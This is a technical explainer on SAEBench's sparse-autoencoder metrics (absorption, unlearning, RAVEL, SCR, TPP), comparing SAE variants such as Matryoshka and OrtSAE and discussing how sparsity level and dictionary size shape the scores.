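On the test tokens, SAEBench measures how much each latent contributes to the letter direction. A latent that fires at strength $a_i$ and has decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$, so the score depends on both halves of the SAE. A token can show absorption only if the probe gets its first letter right, the main latents contribute less than the activation itself contains along $p$, and other latents also contribute. For such a token the score is

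$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in S_{\text{main}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

where $S_{\text{main}}$ is the set of main latents and $S_{\text{abs}}$ the set of absorbing ones. All other tokens score 0. SAEBench averages over every test token that the probe classifies correctly and reports 1 minus the average, so that higher is better.

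Suppose that an SAE has one main latent for "starts with S", and that the activation of each of four test tokens has a component of 8 along the probe direction. The numbers are made up:

| Token | From the main latent | From other latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| short | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| snake | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| sand | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |

On "sun" the main latent works as intended. On "short" it doesn't fire, and a latent for the word "short" supplies the S direction instead. On "snake" it fires too weakly, and two other latents make up part of the difference. The three tokens' scores average 0.44, so the reported score is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. If the main latent had contributed 3 on "snake" and no other latent had added anything, the token would have scored 0, because the SAE would have lost part of the letter information.

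The suite's rule has changed since its first release. In the December 2024 version, Karvonen and colleagues counted a token only if the main latents failed to identify its letter altogether and some other latent supplied at least 40% of the component along the probe. They also required that latent's direction to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe. Only "short" clearly meets these conditions, so the example would give a rate of 0.25, assuming weak firing on "snake" still identifies the letter. The December charts also showed the rate itself, so lower was better.

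The team changed the rule after finding by hand that absorption is often partial and often shared by several latents. The paper's settings remove the 40% and similarity requirements and allow any number of absorbing latents. The looser rule catches cases like "snake", but it can also count an active latent as absorbing if its direction leans slightly towards the probe, even if the latent has nothing to do with spelling. These thresholds and the 0.03 threshold for adding main latents are the score's free settings.

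Unlike both versions, the metric in the original work on absorption also required that ablating the absorbing latent change the model's answer in a spelling task. Karvonen and colleagues dropped that requirement because it fails in later layers, where the model has already moved the first-letter information to another token, so ablating latents at the original token has no effect.

### Scores that feed the reconstruction back into the model

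Loss recovered, defined earlier, is the simplest of these scores. SAEBench computes it on 3,200 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measures L0 on 32,000 passages. Loss recovered requires both the encoder and the decoder, and it has few settings besides the choice of text. The same run also outputs other diagnostics, such as the share of latents that fire very often.

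The unlearning score measures whether someone could use the SAE to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The test uses WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. SAEBench counts how often each latent fires on related biology texts and on WikiText, which contains ordinary encyclopedia articles. It discards latents that fire too often on WikiText, then keeps those that fire most often on the biology texts. Whenever one of these latents fires during the test, SAEBench replaces its value with a large negative number, so the decoder pushes the activation away from that latent's direction.

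SAEBench tries all 16 combinations of three settings: a WikiText limit of 0.001 or 0.01, 10 or 20 latents, and a negative value of size 25, 50, 100 or 200. For each combination, it measures accuracy on WMDP-bio and on four unrelated subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, using only questions that the model originally answered correctly however the options were ordered. It discards any combination with an MMLU accuracy of 0.99 or less and takes the lowest remaining WMDP-bio accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues describe higher scores as better, so the reported score is presumably 1 minus this accuracy. Because the score is the best of up to 16 attempts, a lucky combination can raise it.

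RAVEL tests whether an SAE separates different facts about the same entity. The dataset, by Huang and colleagues, gives several attributes for each entity. SAEBench uses cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with their country of birth, field and gender. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model answers most accurately.

The intervention copies latent values from one entity to another. To make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, SAEBench encodes both "Paris" and "Tokyo", replaces the values of selected latents for Paris with those for Tokyo, decodes the result, and puts it back into the residual stream. If a name has several tokens, SAEBench intervenes only at the last one. The cause score is the rate at which the intended attribute changes, here the country from France to Japan. The isolation score is the rate at which other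 attributes, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

SAEBench selects latents with a learned mask that has a switch for each one, so the user doesn't choose how many to use. It trains the switches on 7,000 examples, half for changing the intended attribute and half for preserving the others, then tests on 3,000 more. The user can set the entities and attributes, the mask's training schedule, and the batch size. According to the PyPI page, batch size can slightly change the results of steps such as mask training. For comparison, the team trained a method that can also learn its own directions, and it scored 0.87.

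The headline score, disentanglement, is the mean of cause and isolation. The appendix of Chanin's audit instead uses "disentangle" for leaving other attributes alone and "isolation" for the combination of the two sub-scores, but its results match the paper's definition. On the 65,000-latent JumpReLU SAE, cause is 0.676, isolation is 0.736 and disentanglement is 0.706, the mean of the other two. Isolation can't be the average because it is larger than both other scores. A 16,000-latent SAE in the audit shows the same pattern, with cause at 0.655, isolation at 0.736 and disentanglement at 0.696.

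An intervention that changed none of the model's answers would still get a disentanglement score of 0.5, because that score is the mean of its cause score (0) and its isolation score (1).

### Spurious Correlation Removal

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) tests whether ablating a few SAE latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. SAEBench takes biographies of male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe can use profession, gender or both. SAEBench then tests it on a balanced set with equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession, so gender no longer predicts profession. If ablating a few gender latents makes the probe better at recognising professions, the SAE has kept gender reasonably separate from profession.

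The method began as SHIFT, by Marks and colleagues, in which a person read through latents and removed the irrelevant ones. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it. To choose latents, they train a second probe on the unwanted attribute itself and give latent $a$ an attribution score for that attribute $c$:

$$I(a, c) = (d_a \cdot P)(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

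$P$ is the probe's weight vector, $d_a$ is the latent's decoder direction, and the second bracket is the difference between the latent's mean activation on texts with the attribute and on texts without it. For example, if a latent for "she" has a dot product of 0.5 with a gender probe and averages 4 on women's biographies and 1 on men's, its score is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. A latent that averages 6 on both sets of biographies gets a score of 0, however well its direction matches the probe. SCR ablates the $N$ latents with the largest absolute scores. The audit's appendix mentions only the difference in activation, but both papers by the SAEBench team include the decoder in the rule.

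SAEBench doesn't let the SAE's reconstruction error interfere with the test. It computes the error first and adds it back after the ablation. With $L$ as the set of ablated latents and $h_i$ as the value of latent $i$, the probe therefore receives

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} h_i d_i$$

which is the original activation minus the contributions of the ablated latents. Any gender information that the SAE failed to capture stays in place. SCR uses both the encoder and the decoder, but it never runs the rest of the language model, so it measures the effect on a probe and not on anything the model writes.

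The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose the biased probe identifies professions in the balanced set with an accuracy of 0.60 ($A_{\text{base}}$). After ablation its accuracy is 0.75 ($A_{\text{abl}}$), while a probe trained directly on profession, without the bias, reaches 0.95 ($A_{\text{oracle}}$). The score is 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43. If the biased probe had started at 0.80, the same gain of 0.15 would have scored 1. If ablation had lowered its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.55, the score would have been −0.14.

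The starting accuracy depends on how the probe was biased. In a balanced set, gender and profession point to the same answer for only half the biographies. On the other half, the probe can get only one of the two labels right, so its accuracies on gender and profession average at most 0.75. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues measured 0.64 for gender and 0.86 for profession on Gemma-2-2B, using professors and nurses. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, they measured 0.77 and 0.72.

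The Gemma probe relied mainly on profession, so the team ablated profession latents to improve its accuracy on gender. The best SAE raised this accuracy from 0.64 to 0.83. In SAEBench, which came later, the unwanted attribute is gender for biographies and sentiment for Amazon reviews, and scores are averaged over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories.

Probe settings affect the balance between the two attributes. With a large batch size, the Gemma probe's accuracy on gender fell below 0.55, which left almost no bias to remove. Smaller batches gave a more even balance, and a high learning rate made the strength and direction of the bias erratic. SAEBench therefore fixes the probe's batch size at 16 and its L1 penalty at 0.001. Chanin reports that both settings affect the score.

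In the 2024 experiments, the team also had the option of using a language model to filter out chosen latents that didn't fit the concept. SCR scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81. SAEBench leaves the filter out because it is costly and could add biases, so a latent can count towards SCR even if no person could say what it represents.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) works on any dataset with several classes, whereas SCR needs one in which two labels can be made to coincide. SAEBench uses five professions from Bias in Bios (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories. For each dataset, it trains a probe for each class, picks the $N$ latents with the highest attribution scores for one class, ablates them, and measures the effect on all five probes. It uses signed scores instead of absolute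 ones, so it picks only latents that push towards the class. SAEBench repeats this for every class and averages the results.

The SAEBench paper prints the formula as

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \text{mean}_{i=j}(A_{i,j} - A_j) - \text{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_{i,j} - A_j)$$

where $A_j$ is the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after SAEBench ablates the latents for class $i$. Suppose that ablating the accountant latents lowers the accountant probe from 0.95 to 0.80 and the other probes from 0.95 to 0.93. The formula gives −0.15 − (−0.02), or −0.13. Good isolation comes out negative, although the paper treats higher scores as better.

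The reported score has the opposite sign from the SAEBench paper's formula. A results file for a Matryoshka SAE on Hugging Face gives an intended drop of 0.0789, an unintended drop of 0.0193 and a total of 0.0596 at $N = 2$. The total is the intended drop minus the unintended drop, so the made-up example would score +0.13. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also defines the score as the drop for the target class minus the mean drop for the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses the SAEBench paper's order, so anyone who implements TPP from a printed formula should check the sign against a real results file.

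*The Signs Were Always There* also points out that TPP is a difference rather than a ratio, so larger edits tend to score higher. If a second SAE lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' by 0.15, it scores 0.15, more than the SAE in the example, even though its side effects are half as large as its intended effect.

TPP uses both halves of the SAE the same way SCR does, with the same probe settings. In the 2024 experiments, scores with and without the language-model filter had a correlation of 0.88. The exception was at the very start of training, when a randomly initialised ReLU SAE did relatively well without the filter. The team attributed this to the SAE's L0 of about 9,000, several times the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

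Both scores depend heavily on the ablation budget $N$. Karvonen and colleagues sweep it from 5 to 500 and use 20 for their main results, as a number of latents that a person could inspect. Chanin's audit calls 10 the canonical value. The same SAE gets quite different scores at the two settings:

| SAE in the audit | SCR, N = 10 | SCR, N = 20 | TPP, N = 10 | TPP, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, 65,000 latents | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
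| JumpReLU, 16,000 latents | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.037 | 0.069 |

SCR scores can be compared only at the same $N$, so a variant that scores 0.26 at $N = 20$ is not necessarily better than one that scores 0.20 at $N = 10$. Karvonen and colleagues found that the differences between variants were consistent for $N$ between 5 and 50 but not at 500. In 2024 they called the choice of $N$ an open problem, since no one knows how many latents a good SAE should have for a given concept.

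### Settings to match

According to its PyPI page, SAEBench takes a total of 115 minutes to evaluate an SAE with about 16,000 latents on a single consumer graphics card. This doesn't include nearly three hours of initial setup, which later SAEs can reuse.

| Score | Part of the SAE | Settings that users can change | Minutes per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | both | text and number of passages | 9 |
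| Automated interpretability | encoder | judge model, prompts, number and choice of latents | 9 |
| Sparse probing | encoder | $k$, datasets, averaging method | 3 |
| sae-probes | encoder | $k$, data setting, type of penalty | 5 |
| Absorption | both | thresholds for main and absorbing latents | 26 |
| Unlearning | both | WikiText limit, number of latents, negative value | 10 |
| RAVEL | both | entities, attributes, mask training, batch size | 45 |
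| SCR | both | $N$, class pairs, probe penalty and batch size | 6 |
| TPP | both | $N$, classes, probe penalty and batch size | 2 |

Each evaluation has a configuration file with its default values, and a separate branch of the code reproduces the paper's setup. The judge model for automated interpretability is harder to keep fixed, because it is a commercial model that its provider can change or withdraw.

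## Which variant wins on which score

### What counts as a win

SAEBench results come as curves that plot a score against L0, with one curve for each variant. If two curves cross, the better variant depends on how the reader uses the chart. Here are some made-up SCR scores:

| | L0 40 | L0 80 | L0 160 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Variant B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

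Variant A has the highest single score and wins at an L0 of 80, so a paper that shows only that L0 could truthfully call A the best. Variant B has the highest average score. Winning at every L0 would be the strongest result, because the choice of L0 could not change the winner, but neither variant does.

Averages can also mislead when the variants' SAEs have different L0s. If a score rises with L0, a variant with SAEs at L0s of 60, 100 and 190 has an advantage over one with SAEs at 45, 85 and 150. Karvonen and colleagues average scores over L0s from 40 to 200 in one chart, but for this reason they tell readers to use it mainly for trends in dictionary size, not for comparing variants.

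### How the SAEBench team trained its SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens from The Pile, in the same order, over about 244,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was 0.0003 for all seven variants. It rose from zero over the first 1,000 steps and fell back to zero over the last fifth of training. For the variants with a sparsity penalty, the penalty also rose from zero over the first 5,000 steps. The Gemma-2-2B activations came from layer 12 of 26, and the team scaled them to a standard size so that the same settings would suit different layers and models.

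This means no variant can win because it saw more or better data. Using one learning rate for all of them is less clearly fair. If 0.0003 suits TopK better than JumpReLU, part of the gap between them comes from the learning rate. The paper doesn't report tuning it separately for each variant.

The team also tracked scores during training for TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents. Many scores reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and then rose slowly. The team warns that larger dictionaries may benefit from more training, and its main comparison uses the largest ones, with about 65,000 latents.

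The paper doesn't report how many random seeds the team used, but each point on a curve probably comes from a single training run. The variants, dictionary sizes, L0 targets and language models make 252 combinations, so two seeds for each would have required 504 SAEs, far more than the "over 200" that the team describes.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing several sparsity levels, partly to guard against statistical noise, because a variant is less likely to lead at four neighbouring L0s by luck than at one. But this doesn't provide error bars, and without them readers can't tell whether a gap of 0.01 is larger than the difference between two seeds.

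### The leaders at 65,000 latents

The table lists the leading variant on each score for Gemma-2-2B, as the team describes the results. L0 usually ranges from roughly 20 to 200, but the paper's main claim about Matryoshka covers 40 to 200.

| Score | Leader in the usual range | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK, at L0 below 100 | most variants are close from 100 to 500 |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | P-anneal beats Gated |
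| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU is last |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU is last |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU is last |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka, or close to the best | ReLU leads above 200 |
| Automated interpretability | none named | |
| Unlearning | none named | ReLU is comparable to the others |

The paper reports that Matryoshka has the best results on five of the eight scores. Karvonen and colleagues repeat that figure in a heading of their March 2025 summary, but below it they write that Matryoshka is best on four scores and "near best" on sparse probing. Four is the safer count, because sparse probing also separates the variants poorly. Its scores all fall in a narrow range, and the team quotes the OpenAI researchers behind TopK, who found their own probing score "quite noisy" even with 61 datasets.

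ReLU wins only on the same score, where it reaches the highest value on the chart at L0s above those researchers normally use. It is the worst of the seven variants on loss recovered, and all the others beat it on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP.

Below an L0 of 100, the order on loss recovered, from best to worst, is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. The order changes on absorption, where Matryoshka is first and P-anneal consistently beats Gated. Someone who chose an SAE by its sparsity-fidelity curve would therefore have chosen BatchTopK and missed the best variant on four other scores.

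Karvonen and colleagues often found it difficult to tell the variants in the middle (TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU) apart on SAEBench. Researchers designed these five mainly to reconstruct activations better. Only Matryoshka and ReLU differ clearly from all the other variants. The team adds that Matryoshka's advantage may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries.

The team does not merge the eight scores because the weights would be arbitrary and the scores differ in scale and noise. But counting wins, as in "five of eight", also merges the scores, giving each test equal weight. SCR and TPP choose latents by nearly the same attribution rule and use texts from the same two datasets, so a variant that does well on one is more likely to do well on the other. I would not read much into the difference between winning five scores and winning four.

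The size of a variant's lead matters more than the number of scores it wins. Karvonen and colleagues say that hierarchical variants (Matryoshka) beat the others "by margins of 30-40%" on some scores, particularly SCR and absorption. They don't say whether these margins are relative or in points, or which L0s and baselines they cover.

The reported gap between two variants can depend heavily on how it is calculated. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka's rate is 44 percentage points lower, or about 90% lower in relative terms. If absorption is reported as 1 minus the rate, as in SAEBench, the scores become 0.95 and 0.51, and Matryoshka's is 86% higher.

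### How later papers claim wins

Researchers who propose a new variant choose which scores to show and which rivals to include. The Matryoshka paper by Bussmann and colleagues covers most of the suite. These choices vary a lot, as two other variants show. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that pushes latents' decoder directions apart. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) proposes HierarchicalTopK, which trains one SAE to work at many values of $k$.

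In all three papers, the main comparison uses SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Variant | Main scores shown | Baselines | L0 | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | reconstruction, model loss, absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability | the six other SAEBench variants | 20 to 320 | one |
| OrtSAE | reconstruction, absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability | ReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka | 25 to 130 | no number in the training details |
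| HierarchicalTopK | reconstruction, automated interpretability | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU | up to 128 | no number given |

The "one" for Matryoshka comes from the paper, in which Bussmann and colleagues trained five SAEs of this size, one for each of five L0 levels.

#### Matryoshka

Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka beat all six baselines on SCR and TPP. On sparse probing, it beat BatchTopK across the whole L0 range but led all the baselines over only part of it. It also split concepts less. At an L0 of 40, it needed an average of one latent to detect a first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK.

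These results agree with the SAEBench paper's but don't independently confirm them. The baselines are SAEs that the SAEBench team had already trained, the Matryoshka SAEs follow the same recipe, and Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers. Later papers also repeat the result as background, which adds no evidence. For example, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes Matryoshka SAEs as best or nearly best on sparse probing, SCR and targeted concept removal.

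#### OrtSAE

OrtSAE starts from the observation that absorption makes decoder directions more alike. In the earlier example, the latent for the word "short" takes over the direction for "starts with S". If the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, the merged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the S latent. Without absorption, the similarity would be 0. Korznikov and colleagues therefore add a term to the BatchTopK loss:

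$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\left(\max_{j \in C_k,\, j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\right)^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $C_1$ to $C_K$ are random groups of latents. For each latent, the term finds the most similar direction in the same group and squares the similarity, so the absorbed pair gets a penalty of 0.71², or 0.5. Training splits the 65,536 latents into eight new random groups at each step, because comparing them all with each other would take about 2 billion comparisons. Any given pair is therefore compared in about one step out of eight. The user sets the weight on this term, which was 0.25 in the main experiments.

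The abstract claims a 65% reduction in absorption and a 6% improvement in SCR over "traditional SAEs". That phrase covers ReLU and BatchTopK but leaves out Matryoshka, which the paper also tested. Here are the results from layer 20 of two models at an L0 of 70, where a lower absorption rate is better:

| | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | SCR, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Llama-3-8B | SCR, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
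| ReLU | 0.371 | 0.144 | 0.490 | 0.060 |
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.322 | 0.070 | 0.151 |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.385 | 0.022 | 0.191 |

OrtSAE beats BatchTopK in all four columns and loses to Matryoshka in all four. Its SCR gain over BatchTopK is 1.4 points on Gemma and 4.8 points on Llama, or 5% and 47% in relative terms. Each result is a single number without error bars, and the gain on Gemma is small enough that another seed might change it.

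Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that Matryoshka scores higher, but argue that OrtSAE gets part of the benefit with smaller drawbacks. At layer 20 of Gemma, OrtSAE explains 83.6% of the variance, compared with 84.3% for BatchTopK and 81.1% for Matryoshka. It also avoids most of Matryoshka's extra training time. OrtSAE is therefore a reasonable compromise for someone who needs good reconstruction, but not the best choice for someone who cares only about absorption or SCR.

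The claim in the OrtSAE abstract that the method finds "9% more distinct features" comes from a comparison with a BatchTopK SAE at the same L0. A latent counts as unique if its cosine similarity with every latent in the other SAE is below 0.2. The 9% is the share of OrtSAE's latents that meet this criterion, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's. This doesn't show that the unique latents represent real concepts, and a penalty on similar directions might produce unmatched latents even if they don't.

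The paper is more valuable as a check on Matryoshka's results. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on a different text collection, OpenWebText, and had reason to hope that their variant, OrtSAE, would come first. Matryoshka still had the highest SCR and TPP scores and the least absorption, but BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE were about equal on sparse probing and RAVEL. The rival group's results therefore give good support to three of Matryoshka's five wins, but not to the other two.

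#### HierarchicalTopK

Where TopK trains for a single $k$, Balagansky and colleagues average the error over every number of latents up to $K$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ most active latents on that token. With $K = 3$, the SAE has to do as well as it can with its strongest latent alone, then with the strongest two, then with all three. Matryoshka also nests its reconstructions, but by a latent's fixed position in the dictionary. Here the order changes from token to token.

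They trained one such SAE with $K = 128$ on a billion tokens and compared it with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at $k$ = 32, 64 and 128, and with several JumpReLU SAEs. The single SAE matched or beat them all on explained variance at every L0 up to 128, even though each baseline had only one sparsity level to learn. Above an L0 of 128, a range they say people rarely use, BatchTopK kept improving as more latents fired.

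On automated interpretability, HierarchicalTopK scored almost the same at L0s of 32 and 128, while the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower at 128 than at 32. The paper shows no results for absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP or RAVEL, and it doesn't compare HierarchicalTopK with Matryoshka. The evidence supports using HierarchicalTopK when someone wants to choose L0 after training, but it doesn't show whether the latents separate concepts any better.

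In the same paper, Balagansky and colleagues measured how much the evaluation method can change a score. They took a TopK SAE trained at an L0 of 64 and replaced the selection of the top 64 with a fixed threshold, chosen to keep the same average L0. Its explained variance fell from 0.858 to 0.851, a drop of 0.007, which is as large as the gap between BatchTopK and OrtSAE at layer 20 of Gemma. Two papers that run TopK SAEs differently could therefore report scores this far apart even if the training was identical.

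#### Selected scores and crossing curves

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) evaluates a change to the SAE's input data with five measures: language-model loss, explained variance, sparse probing with one latent, and SCR and TPP at $N = 20$. It leaves out absorption, RAVEL, unlearning and automated interpretability, on the grounds that the five chosen measures best capture reconstruction and interpretability and are robust for models under 2 billion parameters.

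The stated reason is doubtful for three of the five scores, namely sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues found that these three showed substantially different patterns on a model with 160 million parameters, probably because small models represent the tested concepts less well.

*Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a change to SAE training that adds no new setting to tune, and reports SCR curves that cross. With 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, standard training scores slightly higher up to an L0 of about 110, and the new method leads by a growing margin above that. The crossing is in the middle of the usual L0 range, so a comparison at an L0 of 80 would favour standard training and one at 160 would favour the new method.

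## How sparsity level and dictionary size shape the results

SAEs of the same variant can score very differently. Of the two JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in Chanin's audit, the one with about 16,000 latents scores 0.287 on SCR at N = 10, and the one with about 65,000 scores 0.174. Most scores also rise or fall with L0, so anyone comparing two variants has to hold dictionary size and L0 fixed or correct for the differences.

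### Which scores favour which L0

Karvonen and colleagues aimed for L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Their results run to about 1,000, presumably because some SAEs with a sparsity penalty overshot the highest target. They describe these preferences:

| L0 | Scores that tend to do best there |
|---|---|
| Low | automated interpretability |
| Moderate | sparse probing, SCR |
| High | loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, TPP |

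Their list leaves out unlearning. Some of the other items on it are unsurprising. An SAE with more active latents can nearly always reconstruct more. Absorption saves an SAE one active latent, which helps less when hundreds can fire.

RAVEL and TPP scores are highest at L0s above 400, well beyond the usual range of 20 to 200, and the trend is especially strong for TPP. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that at a low L0, each active latent has to represent several concepts, which makes the concepts harder to separate. That can't be the whole explanation, because SCR tests for the same kind of separation with nearly the same method, and its scores aren't highest at high L0s.

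The team suggests an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise across the scores. Someone who cares mostly about RAVEL would want more active latents, but raising L0 from 80 to 400 would give someone who reads latents by hand five times as many to look through for each token.

L0 also affects which variant scores best. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka is often no better than the others on concept detection and disentanglement, and BatchTopK's lead on loss recovered mostly disappears by an L0 of 100. The best-known SAEBench results therefore apply to fairly sparse SAEs.

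### How a missed target can look like a better variant

Researchers can set L0 directly for TopK but only indirectly for JumpReLU. Suppose that a score depends on L0 alone and rises by 0.06 each time L0 doubles. A researcher trains both variants for the same three targets, and every JumpReLU SAE comes out about 40% too dense. All the numbers are made up:

| Target L0 | TopK: actual L0 | TopK: score | JumpReLU: actual L0 | JumpReLU: score |
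|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.60 | 57 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.66 | 113 | 0.69 |
| 160 | 160 | 0.72 | 226 | 0.75 |

In a table arranged by target L0, JumpReLU scores 0.03 higher in all three comparisons. Testing several sparsity levels doesn't correct the error, because every comparison contains it. On a score that falls as L0 rises, JumpReLU would look consistently worse with the same three SAEs.

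The researcher can avoid the mistake by plotting scores against each SAE's actual L0, which puts all six points on one curve. To estimate the JumpReLU score at an L0 of 80, the researcher can interpolate between the SAEs at 57 and 113. On a logarithmic scale, 80 is halfway between them, so the estimate is 0.66, the same as for TopK.

Averaging over a range of L0s doesn't solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues recommend their chart of averages between L0s of 40 and 200 mainly for trends in dictionary size. It would include an SAE with an L0 of 195 but drop one with an L0 of 205. Even the trends could be slightly distorted if a variant's large SAEs had different L0s from its small ones. A second chart avoids most of this by showing the change from 16,000 to 65,000 latents separately at each level of sparsity.

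### Whether there is a right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value: the number of features active in the language model on an average token. If an SAE's L0 is lower than that, training rewards it for mixing features together. The sparsity-fidelity curve shows only the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, which makes the choice of L0 look like a matter of preference.

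The proof starts with two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear together on another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither. The SAE can use only one latent per input.

- If the latent points exactly along the first feature, it reconstructs that feature perfectly when it appears alone. When both appear, it misses the second one completely, for an error of 1. The average loss is 0.4.
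- If the latent points three parts towards the first feature and two parts towards the second, the error is 0.308 when the first appears alone and 0.077 when both appear. The average loss is 0.154.

Training therefore prefers the mixed latent, although it adds a false trace of the second feature whenever the first appears alone.

The same pressure exists with any number of features. Suppose that latent $i$ starts out correct and then leans slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The loss at first changes at the rate

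$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

$A$ is the set of inputs on which latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but the latent for $j$ is not among the top $k$. $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. Because both are positive, the loss falls as soon as latent $i$ starts to tilt toward feature $j$. Training would therefore move an SAE away from the right features even if it began with exactly those features.

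The proof only partly explains what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed. It assumes an SAE without biases and predicts a lean towards any feature that sometimes gets left out, even if the two features are uncorrelated. In their experiments with five artificial features, the lean vanished when the features were uncorrelated. It became negative when they tended not to occur together, so a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. The decoder bias, a constant offset, may account for the difference. It can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents correct only for inputs where that feature is more or less common than usual.

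In those experiments, each of the five features was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. Another SAE started from the correct answer but had an L0 of 1.8, and training pulled its latents for the four features towards the fifth.

A larger test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features with the same limit on active latents. Anyone choosing between them by the sparsity-fidelity curve would reject the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too high did less harm in this test. At 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent mixed features to some degree. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still gave the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left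 many latents wrong.

No one knows the true L0 of a real language model. As a substitute, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the decoder directions of an SAE with $h$ latents overlap on average:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the 50-feature test, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

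They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on the sae-probes tasks peaked near the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which SAEBench uses, they estimated the correct L0 to be 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100.

The evidence for an exact L0 is weak. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the overlap curve is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range of L0s, and consider it better for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. The agreement with sae-probes is encouraging, but that is only one score. Automated interpretability scores are better at a lower L0, while TPP and RAVEL scores are better at a higher one. The general claim that too low an L0 mixes features has stronger support, because a proof and results on artificial data also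 back it.

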